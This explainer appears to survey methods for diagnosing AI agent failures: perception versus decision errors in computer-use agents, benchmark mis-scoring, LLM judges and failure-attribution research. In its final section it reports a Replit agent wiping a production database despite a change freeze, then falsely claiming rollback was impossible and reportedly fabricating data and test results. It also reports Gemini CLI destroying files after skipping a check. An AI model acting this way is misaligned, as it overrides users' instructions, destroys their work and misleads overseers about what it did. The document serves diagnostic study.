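Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong numbered box. In 54 of them, the element had no box or label, and the model made one up. In the other 46, it found the right box but matched it to the wrong number. The study counts all 100 as grounding errors, but they are also perception errors because the model misread an image each time.

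*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then from matching instructions with on-screen elements to models that operate whole applications themselves. When a single model produces both the plan and the coordinates, a person has no separate matching step to take over. An investigator can still pause the agent before each click and correct the position, but has to infer the intended target from what the model wrote. The gap of 13 percentage points was measured on GPT-4V with the matching methods of 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents click in the wrong place.

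### Whether the agent failed at all

An investigator has to check that the agent really failed before looking for the cause. Benchmarks usually score agents with a script that inspects the final answer, the web address or the state of the machine, and the script can be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audits 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

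They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 22 percent). In 16 cases the agent had succeeded and the script rejected its result. In the other seven, the task was impossible or the environment was broken. Another five runs were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

Some runs are scored as failures even though the agent made no error in perception or planning, and an engineer who trusted those scores would look for a fault that wasn't there. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and still received a failing score. Another was asked to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Others encountered search engines that didn't work or CAPTCHAs that blocked automated visitors.

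The rate of scoring errors varied widely between benchmarks. The audit found that five of 23 failing scores were wrong on WebArena, a set of web tasks, but found no wrong verdicts among 24 on WorkArena, which tests office workflows. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. SeeAct's results suggest a related problem. With people doing the grounding, it completed 51.1 percent of tasks on live sites but only 13.3 percent on saved pages, where the scoring accepted only one recorded route and allowed no wrong step.

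The audit's labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. Across those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7 percent for one of the models to 20.2 percent for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, the number of successful runs that the models recognised as wrongly failed fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

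Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they could not estimate how often a benchmark passes a run that failed. *OSReward* provides evidence on that from a different kind of scorer, a vision-language model that judges a run from its record. Sun and colleagues compared the verdicts of 27 models with human labels for 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. The best model was right 89.7 percent of the time. On 284 especially hard runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7 percent, about what it would have scored by calling every run a failure.

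Two-thirds of the judges' errors were incomplete tasks accepted as finished. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7 percent of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5 to 7 percent, no more than running the same judge twice with some randomness.

An agent that misreads the screen may still report success, and a judge that trusts the report repeats the misreading. On the difficult runs, the judges missed perception failures more often than planning failures, which tend to be visible in the text. A benchmark that uses such a judge to find failures will therefore probably miss too many perception errors and understate their share of the total. The explainer in the robot kitchen had a similar weakness, since it could repeat the mistakes of the detectors it was meant to check.

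### Where grounding is counted

Researchers also disagree about which failures count as perception errors. Sun and colleagues had annotators tag each of 579 failed runs with one or more of four causes:

- *Perception*: the agent imagines a control, misses a pop-up or loading sign, or misreads text.
- *Action*: the plan and target are right, but the agent gets the coordinates, keystrokes or command format wrong.
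- *Reasoning and planning*: the agent reads the screen correctly but plans badly, stops too early or repeats itself in a loop.
- *Memory*: the agent loses or contradicts something it learned earlier.

Annotators tagged 86 percent of the failed runs with reasoning and planning. A single run could have several tags, so other causes could also apply to more than 14 percent of the runs. For example, a run could count under both perception and planning if the agent missed an error message and then made a plan that ignored it.

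By contrast, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AgentVQA* that failures arise mainly before high-level planning begins. They tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from existing collections of web, robot, video, game and spatial tasks, and sorted a sample of wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grounding accounted for 78 percent of its errors on the web questions, and misreading the picture accounted for 71 percent on the game questions.

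Part of this difference comes from the test. Two of the four collections behind the web questions test only where to click, which leaves little room for planning errors. The researchers sampled errors evenly across the collections. If every sampled error from those two was a grounding error, they would make up 50 of the 78 percentage points. Grounding would then account for 28 of the remaining 50 points, or 56 percent of errors on questions about what to do next. The wrong options also included points a few pixels from the right place, which makes precise location unusually important. Each question also allows only one answer, so an agent can't notice a missed click and try again.

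Another weakness is that Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled its own errors, using its written reasoning and the correct answer. People checked 100 of the labels across all five areas and judged them accurate, but that is only about 20 per area if they were evenly spread. The error classes also differ between areas. Mislocating an object in a game counts as visual misreading, while mislocating a button on the web counts as grounding. Perception accounts for at least 78 percent of the web errors if grounding is included and at most 22 percent if it isn't.

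*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used single labels, which makes it easier to calculate the effect of moving grounding. Two people examined each of 204 failed runs from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and looked for the earliest mistake that caused the failure.

| Class | Question for the annotator | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| task reasoning and control | did the agent choose or keep to the wrong plan? | 110 |
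| perception | did it misunderstand what was visible? | 36 |
| grounding and interaction | did it know what to do but act on the wrong target or in the wrong way? | 25 |
| external or system | did the software or benchmark prevent valid progress? | 13 |
| other | | 20 |

Perception errors alone account for 17.6 percent of these failures, or 29.9 percent if grounding and interaction errors are included. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies how agents recover from errors in long tasks, attributes 36.1 percent of its failures to perception and 21.2 percent to planning. Its perception category includes cases where the agent chooses the right target but clicks or drags in the wrong place. Counting grounding and interaction errors as perception in both studies therefore removes about two-thirds of the difference between 17.6 and 36.1 percent. The rest could come from the tasks,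 the agents or other differences in the definitions.

It is more useful for an engineer to ask which repair each label suggests. A model that misreads prices needs better reading of small text, perhaps from a sharper or enlarged screenshot. A model that reads the page correctly but misses the button might need training on coordinates, or a list of named buttons to choose from. Combining the two classes hides this difference. The "action" class in *OSReward* also obscures which repair is needed, because it combines grounding errors with typing errors.

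Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps an agent recover. They restarted 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet one step before the mistake the annotators had identified. With only the earlier history, the agent completed 20 of the tasks. When it also received the annotators' diagnosis and suggested correction, it completed 46. It avoided the original mistake in 75 of those runs, so in at least 29 it avoided the mistake and still failed. The annotators told the agent what to do as well as what went wrong, so the improvement doesn't show which class of error caused the failures.

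### Clicks that do nothing

Dong and colleagues classified the 122 genuine failures with a scheme adapted from one for groups of cooperating agents. Its three tiers cover planning, carrying out an action, and checking the result. They labeled each failure by the earliest error that caused it.

| Tier | Type of failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| planning and specification | repeats a plan without finding an alternative | 20 |
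| | violates the instructions | 18 |
| | relies on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| execution and grounding | acts on the wrong place or control | 9 |
| | uses a tool wrongly | 6 |
| | loses earlier information | 2 |
| verification and feedback | repeats an action without noticing that nothing changed | 36 |
| | stops too early | 8 |
| | checks the result badly or not at all | 4 |
| other or ambiguous | | 14 |

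The most common failure was repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same and showed "No Results". This was a perception error if the agent wrongly believed after each click that the page had changed or was about to, but a decision error if it recognised that nothing had happened and clicked again anyway.

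The scheme similarly places an agent that has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its actions have no effect in the verification tier, and one that can't think of an alternative in the planning tier. But it has no separate class for misreading the screen. Perception errors make up 7 percent of the genuine failures if only the nine wrong-place failures count, and 37 percent if the 36 unnoticed failures count too.

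This also helps explain why grounding errors are much rarer here than in *AgentVQA*. In a multiple-choice question, an agent that chooses the wrong place gets the question wrong. In a live run, an agent that misses a button can usually click again, so the missed click becomes decisive only if the agent doesn't notice it. The same poor aim can therefore appear as a grounding error in one study and a failure to check in the other.

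Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple script could find these failures by looking for repeated actions between identical screenshots, with almost no overhead. They didn't test it, and they warn that a slowly loading page could trigger a false alarm. The same script could also serve as a useful substitution test if it ran while the agent worked and notified it that the screen had not changed. If the agent then tried something else, it had probably missed the lack of change, but if it kept clicking, its choice of action was more likely at fault. Coding agents have a similar problem when they assume, without checking, that a file operation succeeded.

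### Longer tasks and newer agents

Many of these shares describe agents that stronger ones have since replaced. The runs in *CUADebug* came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5, and the audit of scoring errors used existing public runs. Benchmarks have also moved to longer tasks, where an agent has more chances to act on outdated information.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Its analysis found that agents could generally click and write code well enough, but lost track of information, failed to check their work or acted on a screen that had already changed. In the last case, the agent may read the screenshot correctly, but a notification moves the button or a menu closes before it clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* classes this as a timing failure rather than a misunderstanding of the page. By the definition used here, it is still a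 perception error, because the agent's estimate of the current screen is wrong. The drone that combined an old camera image with a newer position had the same kind of fault. Training the model to read screenshots better would not help, but a faster model or a fresh screenshot just before the click might.

*EgoUseBench* (November 2026), a newer paper, breaks down 604 failed runs from four models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. It tests agents that use websites for someone while receiving first-person video of that person's surroundings, and compares this with a more ordinary computer-use setting. GPT-6 Luna classified the failures, and a person decided the cases it left undecided.

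In the computer-use setting, 90.2 percent of failures came from linking the user's description to the wrong item on the website. This is also called grounding, but it differs from missing a button by 40 pixels because an agent could click exactly where it intended and still put the wrong jacket in the basket. *EgoUseBench* uses "perception error" only when the agent acts on a detail contradicted by video it has already received.

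The pattern was different when users could change their request during the task. Linking errors made up half of the failures for Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B. For the other two models, the most common failure, at 45.7 percent, was losing track of what the user wanted, such as by pursuing an item after the user had asked for something else. A repair that worked for one pair of models would therefore miss the most common fault in the other, even on the same websites.

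## Finding the faulty step in traces of language-model agents

Many language-model agents search the web, open files, run code and pass messages to one another, and rarely work from screenshots. Their trace is a long text that records each observation, message and action. When a run fails, an engineer may have to look for the mistake among more than a hundred steps. Identifying the agent or step that caused the failure is called failure attribution, and researchers increasingly use another language model, known as a judge, for this task.

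### The decisive error step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and built a benchmark for it, Who&When. In a failed trace, step t is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one, while keeping everything before it and letting the later steps adapt, makes the run succeed. A trace can contain several decisive errors, so the *decisive error step* is the earliest of them, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

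Who&When contains 184 failed traces of agents answering research questions. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for each question, and these traces have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs agents that browse the web, read files or write code. These have 5 to 130 steps.

The definition describes a substitution test, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the traces, spending about 84 hours on the work. Each was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. Their written guideline was to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent, which also departs from the definition. If one agent makes a small error at step 3 that ruins the run and another makes a glaring error at step 8, the correct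 label under the definition is step 3, but an annotator following the guideline could pick step 8.

### A trace with more than one answer

Suppose a customer asks a team of agents to return a parcel to a shop.

| Step | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search tool | returns an old copy of the shop's returns page, with an address the shop has left |
| 2 | research agent | summarises the page accurately |
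| 3 | shipping agent | books a courier to that address |
| 4 | checking agent | approves the booking without opening the shop's latest email, which gives the new address |

The courier then collects the parcel and takes it to the wrong place.

The earliest error is the stale page at step 1, but a tool produced it, and Who&When assigns responsibility only to agents. Which agent's step is decisive depends on what counts as a correct action. If a correct action is an output that matches the real world, step 2 is decisive, because putting the new address in the summary would have saved the run, even though the research agent accurately reported what it had received. If a correct action is the best one available to the agent at the time, the research agent could have done little more than note the page's age, and the shipping agent would probably still have used the only address it had. The first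 step whose correction would have saved the run is then step 4, where the checking agent could have opened the email.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first unrecoverable failure, which they also describe as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. These two descriptions can refer to different steps too. The team never recovered from the stale page, but it could have until step 4.

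Real traces have the same problem. In one Who&When trace, Barke and colleagues found that the orchestrator had recovered from the labelled mistake by switching from the web agent to the file agent. The run failed only after a later error involving an invented file path. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another trace in which the label marks step 4, where the web agent brought back only a page of search results, which could have been a normal part of the search. At steps 11 and 15 the agent was still clicking on a page that didn't change, and a content filter eventually ended the run.

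Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One traces and considered the labels uncertain in 14. They give three reasons, and some traces had more than one:

- In nine traces, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors.
- In five, responsibility was unclear between agents. For example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
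- In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53 percent of the 15 clear cases but only 7 percent of the 14 uncertain ones. Low scores on Who&When therefore reflect doubtful labels as well as poor judging.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge. In *all-at-once* prompting, the judge receives the whole trace and names the agent and step at fault. In *step-by-step* prompting, it receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it labels wrong. In *binary search*, it chooses the half of the trace it selects as containing the error, then repeats the process on that half.

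With GPT-4o as the judge, all-at-once was best at naming the agent (53.5 percent on average) and step-by-step was best at finding the faulty step (14.2 percent). On the short traces, all-at-once found the step in 12.5 to 13.5 percent of cases, worse than random guessing (19 percent). On the longest traces, all three methods scored close to zero.

Some of the low accuracy had little to do with understanding the failure. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the trace and added a short reminder of the annotators' guideline to the prompt, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One traces rose from 6 to 24 percent.

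Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, retested the task with newer models.

| Judge | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
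| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Newer models are much better at finding the faulty step, but they still miss the labelled step in about half of the short traces and more than 60 percent of the long ones. Scores differ by multiples of about 1.6 percentage points on short traces and 3.6 on long ones, which implies that the test used 63 short and 28 long traces. On the long traces, Opus 4.8 therefore found the step only one more time than Opus 5, which found it in 10 of 28. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5's true rate is 21 to 54 percent.

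Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. In the Magentic-One traces, the web agent makes decisive errors more often than any other agent, so a judge can often name the right agent without understanding the failure. Bi and colleagues leave agent accuracy out of their evaluation for this reason. Knowing the agent is also less useful, since the web agent may have acted dozens of times.

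### Reading the step from the judge's activations

A judge may process a trace well enough to locate the faulty step and still give the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this in seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads.

Their *linear probe* computes a score, w·x + b, from the activations x at the end of a step. They fitted the weights w and the constant b on labelled traces so that faulty steps would score high and other steps low. For a new trace, the probe picks the step with the highest score. The table shows step accuracy for three of the models, compared with the best of three prompting methods.

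| Model and traces | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, short | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 0.5B, long | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3B, short | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3B, long | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B, short | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 7B, long | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |

The probe beat prompting for every model, on both short and long traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it. The comparison is uneven, however, because only the probe learned from labelled traces. It may have learned which kinds of step annotators tend to mark, such as early browsing steps, even if the model had not identified the cause of the failure.

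Their second experiment, *grafting*, gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's answer. It uses attention heads, the components that control how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. On labelled traces, the researchers found the heads that most often attend to the faulty step, and other heads that strongly influence which step number the model outputs. For a new trace, they picked a step by vote among the first group, then pushed the second group's activations towards that step's number. This usually improved on the best prompt, though often by less than the probe did. The heads' attention therefore carries usable information about the faulty step, at least in small models. These results concern the model that reads the trace, so they don't show what the failed agent had represented about its surroundings.

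### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx generates constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet, and gives the judge a list of violations with the evidence for each. Some constraints come from the tools' specifications and the rules of the task, and apply throughout. Others come from what has happened so far in the trace. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies at a given step, and an assertion, which that step must then satisfy. Code checks the simple constraints and a language model checks the rest.

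In one example, a shopping agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a constraint that the number must match the tool's response, recounts the options and finds a different total. This check compares the agent's estimate directly with its observation, so a violation is good evidence of a perception error.

Barke and colleagues tested the method on 170 failed traces they had labelled themselves. Adding the violations raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 29.9 to 42.7 percent on retail customer service, and from 51.9 to 61.5 percent on a mixture of other tasks. It made little difference on Magentic-One traces (32.6 to 34.1 percent) or on cloud-service incidents (80.2 to 81.7 percent), where the typical trace has only three steps. A cheaper version, which generates all its constraints at once, costs about 18 cents per trace, compared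 with 5 cents for the judge alone.

A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of the task on that basis. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51.

### Tracing an error back to its source

In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to separate the step that introduces an error from later steps that only pass it on. Their method first works out how agents should approach the task, using the question, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer. It leaves out the steps in between so that the agents' mistaken reasoning doesn't shape the expected approach. The method then looks for suspicious steps and labels the connections between them. For example, a later step may build on an earlier one, introduce a new error, correct an old one or lead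 nowhere. The method drops errors that never reach the final answer. For each of up to three remaining candidates, it asks a language model whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure.

In the parcel example, this would trace the courier booking back to the summary. It might stop there or continue to the search, depending on whether an accurate summary counts as a source of error under its rules.

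FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0 percent on the short traces and 29.1 percent on the long ones, each with a different underlying model. With GPT-5.4 Mini, leaving out the labelled connections reduced accuracy from 42.0 to 37.3 percent on short traces and from 22.2 to 18.8 percent on long ones, so tracing dependencies helps somewhat. But a model predicts whether a correction would save the run, without rerunning anything. Rafi and colleagues also assume that a small number of steps caused the failure, which may not hold when several errors interact.

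### Learning without step labels

Labelling steps is slow, but an automatic test can often detect that a run failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of failed traces with no steps labelled. Its method, SOAP, runs the traces through a language model and finds the main patterns in the model's activations. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these patterns mostly describe ordinary steps. SOAP gives a high error score to a step that fits a selected group of these patterns poorly.

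The step with the highest score may be a consequence of the mistake, such as a failed retry after a wrong click that looked harmless. SOAP therefore uses attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one, and adds a corresponding part of the later step's score to the earlier step's. Suppose a wrong click scores 2, the final retry scores 5, and only the retry draws on the click. If SOAP passes back 80 percent of the retry's score, the click's score becomes 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, which is higher than the retry's 5.

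With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, SOAP found the faulty step in 47.6 percent of short traces and 34.5 percent of long ones. The best competing method on the same model scored 39.7 and 21.8 percent. SOAP still needs some labels to choose its settings, including which patterns to use and how much of the score to pass back. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the traces for this.

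*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each action using training that the model has already had. Developers usually train a model further by rewarding good results. The score is log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model gives to action a in situation s after and before that training. A low score means that training made the action less likely, which suggests that the action was a poor one. On Who&When, the method's step accuracy came close to that of a method trained specifically for the task.

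The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. The test sets overlap but aren't identical, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Judge or underlying model | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| step-by-step prompt, given the correct answer (2025) | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
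| direct prompt (2026) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| direct prompt (2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Prompting a strong newer model directly worked about as well as using specialised methods with weaker models. Specialised methods might improve the stronger models' results too. But when the label for the faulty step is uncertain, picking the same step as the label doesn't prove that the step caused the failure.

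### Editing a step and running it again

DoVer runs the substitution test in the definition of a decisive error. It divides a failed trace into separate attempts at the task and has a language model propose a faulty step in each. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions at that step, restores the system to its state just before the step, and lets the agents continue from there, running each edit three times.

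Ma and colleagues count a proposed cause as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns but got little or no further. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

| Source of the tasks | Attempts edited | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
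|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

About 18 percent of reruns succeeded on the Who&When questions, 28 percent on the easier GAIA questions and 49 percent on a set of maths problems. In some cases, several different edits each repaired the same failed task, which is direct evidence that a trace can have more than one decisive error.

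A refuted result does not prove that the edited step was sound, because the correction itself may have been wrong. An inconclusive result can show that an agent needs better access to a page rather than better instructions. In one run, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the reference it needed was, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

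Randomness makes these reruns harder to interpret. A language model can act differently each time it receives the same input, so a failed run may succeed on a second try without any edit. If that happens 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least two of three reruns succeed is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent, so about a tenth of useless edits would count as validated. If a good edit raises the success rate to 60 percent, the same rule would miss it 35 percent of the time. The maths result needs particular caution because the agents had solved 91 percent of those problems on the first attempt and might have solved some of the others on a second.

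A fairer test reruns the agent from the same point with and without the edit, then compares the results. An engineer would need about 22 reruns of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 60 percent. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare the problem to flaky tests in ordinary software, which can pass on one run and fail on another even though the program hasn't changed. They write that current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run.

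Some actions also can't be repeated safely. Oh and colleagues give the examples of sending an email and deleting a file, after which an agent can't go back and try again. In the parcel case, a rerun from step 3 would book a second courier. The outside world may also have changed. If the shop has updated its page since the failure, a rerun from step 1 will succeed without any edit.

Engineers can avoid this by running the agents in a copy of the environment with recorded tool responses. But an edited agent may make a search that the original never made, so there is no recorded response to return. The trace alone also isn't enough to rebuild the environment. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When traces for their reruns because the traces contained only the agents' messages, so the researchers had to run the tasks again and save the full state at every step.

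### From a step to a kind of error

Even a perfect answer to the Who&When question doesn't distinguish perception errors from decision errors. "The web agent, step 12" could mean that the agent misread a page or that it read the page correctly and clicked a useless link. Validating the step by intervention doesn't settle which error occurred, because an edited instruction such as "open the second link, which has the 2015 figures" supplies both a missing fact and a better decision.

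Barke and colleagues label the faulty step and classify the failure using nine categories. The following totals for their 170 traces are estimates from the published percentages, and they combine the three categories that lie mostly outside the agent.

| Category | Traces | Perception or decision |
|---|---|---|
| misinterprets a tool's output | 52 | perception |
| invents, alters or omits information | 17 | mostly perception |
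| lacks information from the user | 21 | depends on whether the agent could have asked |
| misunderstands the user's goal and plans wrongly | 13 | perception if it misread the request |
| departs from its instructions or plan | 41 | mostly decision |
| makes an invalid tool call | 1 | execution |
| has no suitable tool, is blocked or meets a system failure | 24 | mostly neither |

The first two categories make up about 41 percent of the failures, and departures from instructions or the plan make up about 24 percent. The mix varies by task. Missing information from the user accounts for a third of the retail failures and none of the Magentic-One failures.

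Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the traces. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 out of a possible 1. The categories are therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently. But all three read the same record, so they could agree on the wrong cause if the record didn't contain the real one.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the category. With the constraints and a checklist, it recognised every misread tool output in the retail traces but never recognised missing information from the user, the most common category there. Unlike a misread output, missing information doesn't contradict anything in the trace.

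Bi and colleagues divide problems with information more finely. *Wrong context* means that the agent relied on irrelevant, misleading or invented information. *Insufficient context* means that the information was missing from its input, and *context miss* means that the agent had the information but overlooked it. An engineer might fix insufficient context by adding a source, and a context miss by shortening the input or using a better model. The scheme groups all three under reasoning, together with failure to follow instructions, so a count of reasoning failures combines perception and decision errors. Its other two groups cover actions, such as faulty tool calls, and control flow, such as stopping too early.

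Their tool, AgentScope, identifies insufficient context by looking for statements such as "cannot be determined" and checking whether the information is absent. This check would miss an agent that guesses without mentioning the gap. To test the tool, Bi and colleagues introduced failures into successful runs, producing 303 traces in which the faulty step and the type of failure were known. AgentScope found the step in 28 to 35 percent of traces and the type in 42 to 46 percent. A plain judge given the same list of types found the step in 2 to 4 percent and the type in 18 to 21 percent. AgentScope's type score is generous because it counts a trace as correct if any of the types the tool reports is right.

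*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links sixteen causes of failure to seven kinds of repair. Its tool, FlowFixer, addresses gaps in a model's knowledge by using a stronger model or adding information, and conflicting context by separating the sources. It tightens the prompt for both planning errors and poorly written prompts, so it doesn't have to tell those two apart. It repaired 71.3 percent of the failed workflows in its test, but as with the robot that lit the wrong burner, a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

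Any of these schemes could miss the original problem in the parcel example. An investigator can look for it by comparing each stage with the one before it.

| Comparison | A mismatch suggests | In the parcel trace |
|---|---|---|
| tool output and the real world | stale or false information | mismatch |
| agent's summary and tool output | a misreading | match |
| agent's action and the summary | a decision error | match |

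The T-shirt constraint is an example of the second comparison, which the parcel trace passes. The shipping agent acted on a false address, and its action would have been right if the address had been correct. The first comparison requires evidence from outside the recorded steps, such as the shop's current page or its email.

The checking agent's failure is harder to classify. The agent wrongly took the address to be current, which is a perception error, but it also approved the booking without opening an email that would have corrected the mistake. An engineer can add the email's text to the agent's input and rerun step 4 several times in a copy of the environment. If the agent still approves the old address, it is failing to use information it has. If it rejects the booking, it can use the information, and the repair is to make it open the email before approving.

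## Coding agents that deleted data: false belief or wrong aim

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer or servers, so acting on false information can do permanent damage. Two of them destroyed their users' data in July 2025. One seems to have had a false belief about the file system. The other broke an explicit instruction, and the public evidence doesn't show what it believed at the time.

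### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reports that he described himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating the new folder first. The command to create it failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.

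If the destination of a Windows move command doesn't exist, Windows renames the file instead. Suppose an agent tries to move files A, B and C into a missing folder called "new". A becomes a file called "new", B overwrites it, and C overwrites B, so only C survives, under the name "new".

Vanlightly, who read the transcript, reports in *Remediation* that the agent ran one check. It listed the original folder, found no files and declared this stage complete. But a successful move would also have left that folder empty, so the check could not detect the failure. Listing the destination would have revealed the failure. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

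This was a perception error, since moving the files would have been right if the folder had existed. Gupta blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which looks at the disk to confirm that a command has worked. Skipping that check can also be a decision error. Suppose, as an invented example, that creating a folder fails once in 1,000 attempts, a check takes one second, and the files hold eight hours (28,800 seconds) of work. Skipping the check saves one second but loses an average of about 29 seconds of work. An agent that was 99.9 percent sure the folder existed should therefore still have checked. If the agent saw no chance of failure, its fault was overconfidence, which is a perception error.

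The diagnosis also depends on what the failed command returned. If Windows printed an error message and the model received it, the agent overlooked or misread it. If the message never reached the model, the fault lay in the software around the model. Neither WinBuzzer nor Vanlightly reports which happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to a "purported" record of the whole session, which should show what happened if it is complete.

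### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent about a week building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the production database, the one the live application used. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. In a reply quoted by Hackaday (2025), the agent cited a project file with instructions to make no more changes without permission and to show every proposed change first.

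The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The agent could have checked its claim against Replit's documentation, which stated that a rollback reverses database changes, as quoted by The Stack. Hackaday repeated the false claim as fact.

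SFist (2025) also reports that, by Lemkin's account, the agent tried to hide the incident by fabricating reports and user data. But in The Register's chronology, Lemkin complained about fake data and false test results before he discovered the deletion, so some of the fabrication was probably not an attempt to hide it. The agent made the false claim about the rollback afterwards, but it would have made the same claim if it had misunderstood the rollback feature.

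| | Gemini CLI | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| what the user had told it | rename the folder and move its contents to a new one | make no changes without permission |
| what it observed | the result of the failed command, if that reached the model; later, an empty source folder | unknown |
| what it took to be true | the new folder existed | unknown |
| what it did | moved each file to a missing destination | changed the live database |

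At least three explanations fit the Replit case. The freeze instruction may have dropped out of the model's input, or the model may have overlooked it, which would be an observation error. The agent may have thought the command was harmless or mistaken the live database for a test copy, which would be an error of understanding. Lemkin complained that Replit didn't cleanly separate test and live versions, so a database mix-up is plausible. Or the agent may have had the facts right and run the command anyway, which would be a decision error.

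### Later deletions

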